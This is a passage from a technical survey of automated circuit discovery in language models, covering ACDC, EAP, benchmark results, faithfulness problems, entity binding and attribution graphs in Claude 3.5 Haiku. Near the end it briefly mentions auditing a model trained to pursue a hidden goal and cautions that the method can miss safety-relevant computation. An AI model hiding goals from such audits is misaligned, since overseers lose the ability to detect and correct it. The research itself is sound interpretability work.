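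Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer of this kind, with two heads, and ran their three methods on it. ACDC kept one head, the gradient ranking kept neither, and the learned mask kept one along with some parts that do nothing. They say the problem has many easy fixes, but that it is less clear which would help on real language models.

A search that maximises the logit difference also misses negative heads, because they lower it. ACDC did not find these heads at any threshold when it used this score. With the KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, 0.00398, where it kept 443 edges. That larger circuit also included heads that Wang and colleagues do not list, such as 9.2 and 11.11. These count as mistakes in the grading, but some may belong to the circuit.

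### Results on the MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared the faster methods on four tasks and four language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They scored each method by the area between its faithfulness curve and the line at 1, where a smaller area is better. They also trained one model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task, which let them grade the edges directly against that circuit, with 1 as a perfect score.

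| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
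| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run | 0.74 |

In these first results, from 2025, the input version of EAP-IG did best on average, but its lead was small. Its mean distance across all 11 combinations of task and model was 0.07, compared with 0.08 for plain EAP. Methods that choose whole nodes rather than edges did much worse, because including a node means including all its outgoing edges. Mueller and colleagues did not test ACDC itself.

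Surprisingly, exact patching performed best only on GPT-2 Small and did worse than random scores on the known circuit, even though it measures what the gradient methods only estimate. This may be partly because it is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer prompts. But they also point out that it tests each edge on its own in an otherwise intact model. As in the max(a, b) problem, the sum of many such tests need not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges at once.

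The choice of replacement values also affects the ranking. On GPT-2 Small, EAP scored 0.03 with altered prompts and 0.28 with means (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark evaluates circuits with altered prompts. A method therefore does well partly because it searches under the same conditions as the test.

### When the score picks the worse circuit

The benchmark shows which method finds circuits with good scores, but not whether a good score means a good circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing two circuits of equal size to see whether the one that behaves more like the model gets the better faithfulness score.

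They gave each circuit two marks:

- Faithfulness, F, is the negative of the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, averaged over 100 prompts. Higher is better.
- Behaviour, Q, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts, including the model's mistakes. On greater-than, Q is instead how often the circuit names a later year.

Q was always computed by filling in the missing edges with values from other prompts. F was computed that way too, and also with mean values and with zeros. A pair of circuits is misranked when one has the higher Q and the other has the higher F. The circuits in a pair are the same size because a larger circuit would tend to preserve more of the behaviour anyway.

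Geng and colleagues first tested faithfulness without search programs. They swapped some parts of published circuits for parts from outside the circuit, producing many circuits of the same size. On four tasks in models trained in the ordinary way, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits when both measures used values from other prompts. Using zeros instead sometimes raised the rate sharply, from 4.4% to 53.4% on the greater-than task. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave the right kind of answer 25.5 percentage points less often on average.

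They then collected circuits from real searches, running four programs 30 times each per task and cutting the results to the size of the published circuit. One of these programs, Edge-SP, learns a mask over edges. These are the results for the same four tasks, with values from other prompts.

| Program | Pairs misranked | Mean loss in Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
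| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

The losses are small despite the high rates. Geng and colleagues ran each prompt with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a point of Q is three answers out of 300. Differences of that size are partly noise. EAP-IG probably has the highest rate because its circuits are so alike. On the indirect-object task, they agree with the model 98% of the time on average, so there is little difference between them. F and Q also measure different things. A circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely overall and still give a different answer on a few prompts where the model's top answers are nearly tied. Such a circuit isn't obviously the worse explanation.

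Some failures are harder to dismiss. Among the edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs lost at least 5 points even with values from other prompts. With zeros, misranked circuits from Edge-SP lost 11.75 points on average. Changing the formula did not help much. Over all four programs, the KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, the logit difference 16.4%, and the difference in probabilities 17.6%.

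Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. To test a circuit alone, the researcher replaces every signal from outside it, including some that the circuit's parts take as input. Suppose a unit fires when x + y is above 1, where x comes from inside the circuit and y from outside. In the intact model x is 1 and y is 0.5, so the unit fires. If the test replaces y with 0 from another prompt, the unit doesn't fire, and a circuit made of the right parts appears to fail. Another circuit may score better only because the replacements disrupt it less.

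To test this explanation, they chose 100 misranked pairs that stayed misranked on fresh prompts and differed by at least half a point of Q. They left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model. They made up to 50 attempts per pair, each restoring between 5% and 80% of the groups of outside connections, chosen at random. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one attempt made the circuit with the higher Q rank first on faithfulness, both on the prompts used for the search and on held-out ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups, typically the connections into a single node, was enough.

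The 96 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Fifty attempts allow many chances to reverse a close ranking, and a similar search might overturn many correct rankings too. Restoring 80% of the groups also gives both circuits back much of the model, including information they might be unable to compute themselves. The 60 repairs with small restorations are better evidence that a few outside signals can determine which circuit ranks higher.

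Context distortion also can't be the whole explanation. In half of the 100 cases, F and Q both came from circuits running on values from other prompts, so the distortion affected both. Something else, such as the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers, must have helped separate them. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that Q tests behaviour, not mechanism, and that they have no score that isolates a circuit without disturbing it.

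### How much circuits change with the data

Even a sound score is an average over a particular set of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample and examines how much the circuit would change with a different sample.

They started with exact patching on GPT-2 Small and the indirect-object task to rule out approximation error as a cause of variation. An edge's effect still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Some of the variation may be real, since a model can use different mechanisms for different prompts.

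They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on three tasks and three models, GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. In the main test they bootstrapped the original dataset, making 100 new datasets by picking prompts from it at random and allowing repeats. They compared the resulting circuits by overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, and by error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

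| Change to the data | Mean overlap | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of 20 edges would share about 14. Bootstrapping changes the circuits most, which is odd because it uses no new prompts. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, but new prompts from the same generator should bring sampling noise too. A bootstrapped dataset does contain fewer distinct prompts, because some are repeated. The averages also cover slightly different tasks, since the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement.

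The search settings also mattered. On greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one change of settings gave an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit. But these circuits were tiny, with 10 to 33 edges on greater-than and 3 to 12 on the indirect-object task, and those for indirect objects disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits this poor can be expected to differ from one another, so their instability does not show that a good circuit would be as fragile. Méloux and colleagues note that their measure counts every edge equally, so a stable core could be hidden among edges that vary. They recommend that researchers publish the overlap under bootstrapping along with any circuit.

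### Use as a first pass

These limitations would not matter to a researcher who wanted only a list of places to look. Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as a coarse search that generates hypotheses, to be followed by finer tests of what each part represents. They say it is not mature enough for uses in which society depends on knowing exactly what a model does. Atkinson thinks the algorithm is less valuable than the idea that circuit discovery can be automated and graded, and in 2024 he judged that this idea had held up reasonably well.

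The arguments for automating the search are speed and coverage, since a program tries edges that a person would skip. On the docstring task, ACDC found a circuit with 258 edges and a KL divergence from the model of 0.33. The eight hand-picked heads, with all their connections, had 464 edges and a divergence of 0.83. Only ACDC's circuit scored the right variable name above the alternatives on average.

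A study of pronouns shows the intended use of ACDC. GPT-2 Small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he", and a group led by Chris Mathwin used ACDC to investigate how. The busiest node in the resulting graph was an MLP layer at the word "is", which seems an unlikely place for the model to store Dave's gender. Mathwin's group then tested this finding with experiments that did not depend on ACDC's score. They checked the attention patterns in ordinary runs of the model and used path patching to confirm that the route through "is" mattered.

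Gradient methods take little enough compute that a researcher can run the search on several resampled datasets and begin with the edges that recur. However, repeating the search won't recover a redundant part. If ACDC tries the edges in the same order each time, it will drop the same head from an interchangeable pair on every run, and only a test that removes several parts together will reveal the dropped head.

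## Several mechanisms under one task label in entity binding

Automated circuit discovery assumes that a model handles every prompt in a set in the same way, and entity binding is a good task for checking this assumption. The model is given a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", followed by "Box D contains the", and the correct answer is "key". To answer, it must connect each object with its box and later use the box to find the object.

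### From one mechanism to three

In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues reported that a single circuit performs this kind of task, finding the answer by position. The model determines that box D is in the first clause, then retrieves the object from that clause. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) point out that the strong evidence for this account comes from lists of two or three clauses. With seven clauses, Prakash's group still found a positional mechanism, but it predicted the model's behaviour poorly.

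Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed a lexical and a reflexive mechanism in addition to the positional one. Suppose the model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and has to say what Tim loves. A positional mechanism stores "fourth clause". A lexical mechanism stores "Tim" and retrieves what is paired with that name. A reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the word "tea", set up in an earlier step. All three lead to "tea", so this prompt alone cannot distinguish them.

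The researchers therefore patched in the final token's residual stream from a second prompt. In that prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. With this patch, each mechanism predicts a different answer to the first prompt.

| What the patch carries over | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Position: the second clause | jam |
| Lexical: whatever goes with Ann | ale |
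| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing | tea |

An answer of "pie" is ambiguous, because the patch might have carried over the finished answer rather than a pointer. To check, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first prompt. The same kind of patch no longer produced the second prompt's answer, presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to. A patch one layer later did produce it, so the model could give an answer that was not in its list.

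In lists of 20 clauses, Gemma-2 2B relied almost entirely on position for clauses at the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the unexplained answers came from neighbouring clauses. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise and mattered more there. Which of them the model used depended on word order, because a token cannot attend to later tokens. The token "tea" can carry information about Tim, but "Tim" comes too early to carry information about tea, so the lexical mechanism cannot answer "Who loves tea?". The answer to the question about box D is also the earlier word in its clause, so on this account the model should combine position with a reflexive pointer.

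Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of the object in clause i:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) × [i = l] + w_ref(r) × [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p. The weights were fitted to the model's average outputs under patching. On held-out combinations of p, l and r, the predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's average outputs, where 1 is a perfect match.

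Putting all the probability on clause p scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for spreading it evenly over the list. This is a harsh version of the older account because it gives no credit for near misses. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word of the clause the question asked for. Position therefore explains more than one would conclude from the 0.44, though the other two mechanisms still add a good deal. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

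In this targeted search, the researchers named three mechanisms and built prompts on which the mechanisms would produce different answers. An automated search over ordinary prompts doesn't include this step.

### One circuit for two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao tested what an automated search finds when its prompts require different mechanisms. They ran EAP-IG, the gradient-based method, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with sets of 600 prompts. Each set contained only sums such as "10 + 50 =", only lists of two boxes, or half of each. They kept the top 5% of edges and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task.

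| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two single-task circuits fail on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as each of them on its own task. Its edges explain why: 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% in only the addition circuit, 55% in only the binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search has combined two circuits into one, which can't be detected from the faithfulness score.

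Averaging edge scores over a mixture of tasks can preserve the edges that are important for each task. In a made-up example, an edge that scores 0.8 on addition and 0 on binding averages 0.4 over an equal mixture, which still ranks it above an edge that scores 0.1 on both.

Rai, Geva and Yao found this pattern in all ten task pairings they tested with EAP-IG across three models, and in the one pairing for which patching every edge directly was feasible. Plain attribution patching reproduced it in seven of nine pairings. One exception was addition with entity binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on binding, so the search had in effect found a circuit for addition alone. These methods therefore risk merging mechanisms but don't always do so.

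### Variants of the same task

Researchers don't mix sums and boxes by accident, so the more worrying case is a set of prompts that they regard as one task. Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of name. In one series, they listed eight boxes and asked about each one in order.

They found a circuit on each variant and ran it on other variants that differed in one respect. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than expected from resampling the test prompts.

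| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Qwen2.5-7B shows one of the task's largest failures: on prompts that ask about the eighth object, the circuit for the eighth object scores 0.93 and the circuit for the first scores 0.27. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full table gives 0.80.) The first circuit scores between 0.68 and 0.89 on the second to seventh objects, so most of the drop comes at the eighth. The eighth circuit, however, does well on prompts about the first object, scoring 1.22.

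All three binding pairs that failed both ways also involve the eighth position. This partly fits the finding that models rely more on position at the ends of a list. But given that finding, we would also expect the first and eighth positions to resemble each other, and in Llama that pair is one of the three that failed.

The 86 one-way transfers are hard to interpret. Rai, Geva and Yao suggest that one mechanism may include the other or that the two may partly overlap. Some of the failures may come from a poor circuit. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on lists of three boxes scores 0.41 on those lists and 0.44 on lists of eight. This counts as a failure to transfer because the circuit found on the eight-box lists scores 1.06 on them, even though the three-box circuit does no worse there than on the three-box lists.

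Even a failure in both directions can be slight. The eighth-position circuit counts as failing on questions about the fourth object with a score of 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the fourth-position circuit. The margin of error covers only the choice of test prompts, not the possibility that a second search on the same variant would return a different circuit.

Circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts shared 58% of their combined edges. The median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred both ways, 55% for pairs that transferred one way, and 45% for pairs that failed both ways. Only the last group was noticeably below the same-variant figure.

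The most convincing case comes from replacing names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X" in the indirect-object task. In all three models, the circuit found on either version failed to transfer to the other. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on labels.

### Grouping the prompts before the search

Rai, Geva and Yao propose data-driven circuit discovery as a remedy. It adds a sorting stage before the search program, which stays unchanged.

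1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. Mark those edges 1 and all others 0.
3. Compress each prompt's list of ones and zeros, which has about a million entries for Llama, to 20 numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible.
4. Sort the prompts into groups with similar numbers, using a standard clustering algorithm.
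5. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

The method separates different tasks well. When GPT-2 was given a mixture of indirect-object and repeated-sequence prompts, the method produced seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. Circuits from the sequence groups scored near zero on almost all the indirect-object prompts, and vice versa. When the researchers split the same prompts at random, every group contained both tasks and its circuit worked on both.

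The results are weaker within a task. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, the method largely separated the two variants. All of the indirect-object prompts and 87–99% of the binding prompts landed in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% expected from random assignment. But different wording may change the scores even if the mechanism stays the same, so the circuits are a better test than the groups. Only four of the seven pairs yielded circuits that clearly covered different variants, and a fifth showed this more weakly. Random splits produced such circuits for two pairs. On the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than splitting at random.

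These within-task results also depended on the researchers telling the program how many groups to make. When the program set the number itself, it typically made about ten groups where there were only two or three variants. Someone studying an unfamiliar model would not know the right number.

Grouping also cannot separate mechanisms that work together on the same prompt, as the three binding mechanisms do. Questions about the middle of a list would all use some mix of them, and the circuit for that group would contain the whole mix. In Qwen2.5-7B, the prompts about the third and fourth objects were scattered across several groups instead of forming their own.

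### A separate circuit for each prompt

The averaging can be avoided altogether by tracing each prompt on its own. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this from a single run of the model, without altered prompts. They start from the fact that a head's attention score, before the softmax, splits into a sum:

score = Σ σ_k × (u_k · x_d) × (v_k · x_s)

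Here x_d is the residual stream at the head's current position, and x_s is the residual stream at the token it attends to. The paired directions u_k and v_k and the strengths σ_k come from the head's weights. Each x is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so the program can list how much each component contributed along each direction. It removes the largest contributions until the head stops attending to that token, and records what it removed as the circuit's edges. Then it repeats this for the heads those edges came from.

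Franco and colleagues traced circuits for many indirect-object prompts and grouped the circuits by similarity. The GPT-2 Small circuits fell into two clean groups, according to whether the recipient's or the giver's name came first. The Pythia-160M circuits fell into many smaller groups that followed the wording of the sentence frame.

Both groups in GPT-2 use name-mover 9.9, but the head receives markedly different signals. When the recipient comes second, four heads tag that name with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and 9.9 detects the tag. When the recipient comes first, the tag does not help, and 9.9 uses vaguer cues about parallel structure. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are only suggestive. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of the signals had a label that fitted their strongest examples better than random text. The method also does not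 trace what led an MLP layer to write a signal.

Wang and colleagues used both name orders in their prompts, so their circuit had to cover both. An edge shows that one head feeds another, but not which signal it carries. This may be why the edge-level results of Rai, Geva and Yao show a less clear division. In GPT-2 Small, their circuit for prompts with the giver first scores 0.55 on prompts with the other order, close to the 0.59 scored by the circuit for that order. The circuit for the other order scores only 0.52 on giver-first prompts, where the giver-first circuit scores 0.85.

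### Consistency and specificity

Whether the prompts of a task appear to share a mechanism also depends on the units. Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, in five models and on six tasks. The tasks include addition and indirect objects but not entity binding. They then measured two properties:

- Consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit made up of units that recur in at least half of the task's prompts.
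- Specificity is how much more accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's.

| Units | Median consistency | Mean specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

When circuits are made of whole components, each task appears to have one stable mechanism, but removing any other task's circuit harms performance nearly as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their tasks but overlap little from one prompt to the next. Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in the one model tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers, which probably do general processing that any task needs.

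These figures come from EAP-IG. A second attribution method gave somewhat more specific component circuits, with a gap of 5.4 points, but often selected different components. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

The low specificity can be consistent with the addition and binding circuits failing on each other's task, because the experiments differ. Li and Subramani removed a circuit from the model, while Rai, Geva and Yao ablated everything outside a circuit. If two tasks need the same MLP layers, removing those layers harms both, but each task's circuit may still lack components the other task needs.

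Calling a set of prompts one task is therefore a hypothesis that the model handles them all with the same mechanism. The usual automated search doesn't test this hypothesis, because the circuit it finds can score well even if the hypothesis is false. A researcher can test it by splitting the prompts, finding a circuit on each part and running each circuit on the other part. But the researcher first has to think of a split that matters, such as asking about the last box instead of the first. Grouping prompts by attribution has so far found such splits reliably only when the difference was large.

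## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Tracing one prompt at a time avoids the assumption that a whole set of prompts shares a mechanism. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two companion papers that trace single prompts through learned features rather than attention heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. They wanted to study the model with as few assumptions as possible, so that the results could surprise them.

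### Building the graph

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers using features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for the layer's computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, the activations of the features there are

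a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The estimate of the MLP output at layer l adds up the contributions of all features up to that layer:

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), for k from 1 to l

Training adjusts the weights W_enc and W_dec to keep both the error and the number of active features small. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it missed a substantial part of what the MLP layers do.

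Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers produces a replacement model, which is easier to interpret but often behaves differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on an 18-layer research model. Their best transcoder had an error of about 11.5%, but the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident.

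To get closer to the original model, the researchers adjust the replacement model to the prompt they are studying. They add error nodes, which supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's estimates, and freeze the attention patterns and layer normalisation scaling factors at their values in the original model. The adjusted version reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because of the error nodes, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

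With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight covers every route from s to t that runs through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another feature. All the effects on a feature add up to its value before the threshold. In a made-up example, a "Texas" feature might receive 3.0 from "Dallas", 0.8 from "state", −0.3 from another feature and 0.5 from an error node, for a total of 4.0. The 0.5 can't be interpreted, and it can't be traced further back because error nodes have no inputs.

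The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a program prunes it. The program ignores the signs of each node's inputs, scales them into shares that add up to 1, and multiplies the shares along each path to the output. If "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas", "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 0.4 of the input to the output, that path has a strength of 0.12. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output, and the program drops the nodes and edges with the least influence. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and cuts the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

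Researchers then read the passages of text that activate each remaining feature, label the feature by hand, and merge features that play similar roles into groups called supernodes. For example, a prompt asking for the acronym of a "National Digital Analytics Group" activated three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped the three together because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

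### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the attribution graph. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin".

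The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. To inhibit a group of features, they set each feature's activation to a negative multiple of its normal value, a stronger intervention than removing the features.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
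| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" barely changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives completions that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

For the last test, they first built a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had "California" features where the first graph had "Texas" features. They then inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this circuit.

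The swap is good evidence for the middle step, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and only the model's representation of the state had changed. But the example is less open-ended than it looks, because Lindsey and colleagues began by asking whether the model takes two steps, and earlier studies had already found two-step recall in other models. Here, the graph mainly saved them from guessing where the model represents Texas.

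### The rhyming couplet

The poem is a better test of open-ended search because the researchers expected a different result. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, where features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would jointly promote "rabbit". But when they traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found important features on the line break, before the second line had begun. Features on the word "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These word features then fed into "say rabbit" features at the end of the line.

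The researchers tested this by changing the features at the line break. When they inhibited "rabbit", the model rewrote the line to end in "habit". To test whether location mattered, they also inhibited "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. If the feature simply made "green" more likely wherever it was active, injecting it near the end of the line should have worked too.

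The candidate words also affect the words that come before them. In a graph traced back from the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, such as phrases beginning "like a". Inhibiting "rabbit" changed the wording at this point to suit "habit". When the model wrote the whole line again after an intervention, it changed the sentence structure so that the line could end in the new word. The evidence supports calling this planning, in the limited sense that the model represents possible endings early and uses them to choose the words leading up to them, but it does not show that the model compares complete lines.

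In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" and got a line ending in the injected word 70% of the time. One line printed among the successes ends in "hare", so they may have counted near misses. The 70% measures how well the features can steer a poem, not how often the model plans one. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features or the model may not have planned, and the method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

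A targeted search could have found the same mechanism, but only if someone had first suspected that the model represented the rhyme before beginning the line. A researcher could then have trained a probe to read the coming rhyme from the activations at each token. Lindsey and colleagues accept that a program can check every token and layer in turn, but they expect it to become harder to guess what to look for as models grow more capable.

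### Where hypotheses return

The researcher still chooses the prompt and the output token to trace. For instance, the graph traced from "rabbit" explains the rhyme, and the one traced from "like" explains the comparison. A behaviour that depends on a whole paragraph has no single token to trace from.

Feature labels are hypotheses too, and Ameisen and colleagues found that theirs were often wrong. They could check the labels of addition features by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and seeing exactly when each feature was active. One feature they had labeled "the sum ends in 5" responded more narrowly, to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They point out that mislabeling must be much worse for the dozens of features related to refusing a request, where no complete set of inputs exists.

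Grouping features into supernodes can hide how specific the features are. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A "say during" supernode would therefore contain different features on different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues saw something similar when they asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs.

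A graph normally shows only active features, so finding a mechanism that works by keeping a feature off requires a hypothesis. Claude has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names suppress. The researchers found them by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin", which they would have had no reason to do unless they already suspected that familiarity mattered.

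Confirming a graph by intervention also involves choices. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not fit the groups to the results. But they typically tried the intervention over different ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect. Some agreement between the graph and the measured effects is also guaranteed, because their procedure holds the earlier layers at values that the graph implies. They therefore relied most on changes in the model's output.

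The researchers believe the graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, though they call this a subjective judgement and did not register their predictions in advance. They also value the method's speed. When it works, an experienced person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and see the overall picture in an hour or two, before running any tests. These figures exclude the time needed to train the transcoder.

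### Error nodes and failed graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is rough, they state no criterion for satisfying insight, and the published cases are all selected successes. Even in those cases, they say, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model is doing.

Error nodes account for some of the failures. One prompt used scrambled spelling to request malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They were not surprised, because the text was unlike most of the transcoder's training data. Auditors will often care about unusual inputs like this one.

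Attribution graphs helped Lindsey and colleagues study a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. But they think the method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so they warn that finding nothing concerning should only slightly reduce one's suspicion of a model.

Better transcoders have reduced the unexplained part, though recent gains are small. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a transcoder that can use more of its active features in some layers than in others. Its replacement score, the share of influence from input to output that passes through no error node, was 0.04 higher over 100 prompts than that of a transcoder with a fixed number of active features per layer. Its completeness score, which gives partial credit for nodes that features mostly explain, was 0.008 higher.

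### Explaining attention

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the original graphs also left out why the model attends to a particular word. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", as a model with induction heads should. The graph traced the answer to the earlier "Sally" but did not explain why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this was a step backwards, since older methods had explained induction. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

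In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues published a partial fix in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Like the prompt-by-prompt tracing of Franco and colleagues, their method splits a head's attention score into a sum, but most of the terms are pairs of features, one from each of the two positions. They list the pairs that contribute most. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, to identify the heads whose scores need explaining.

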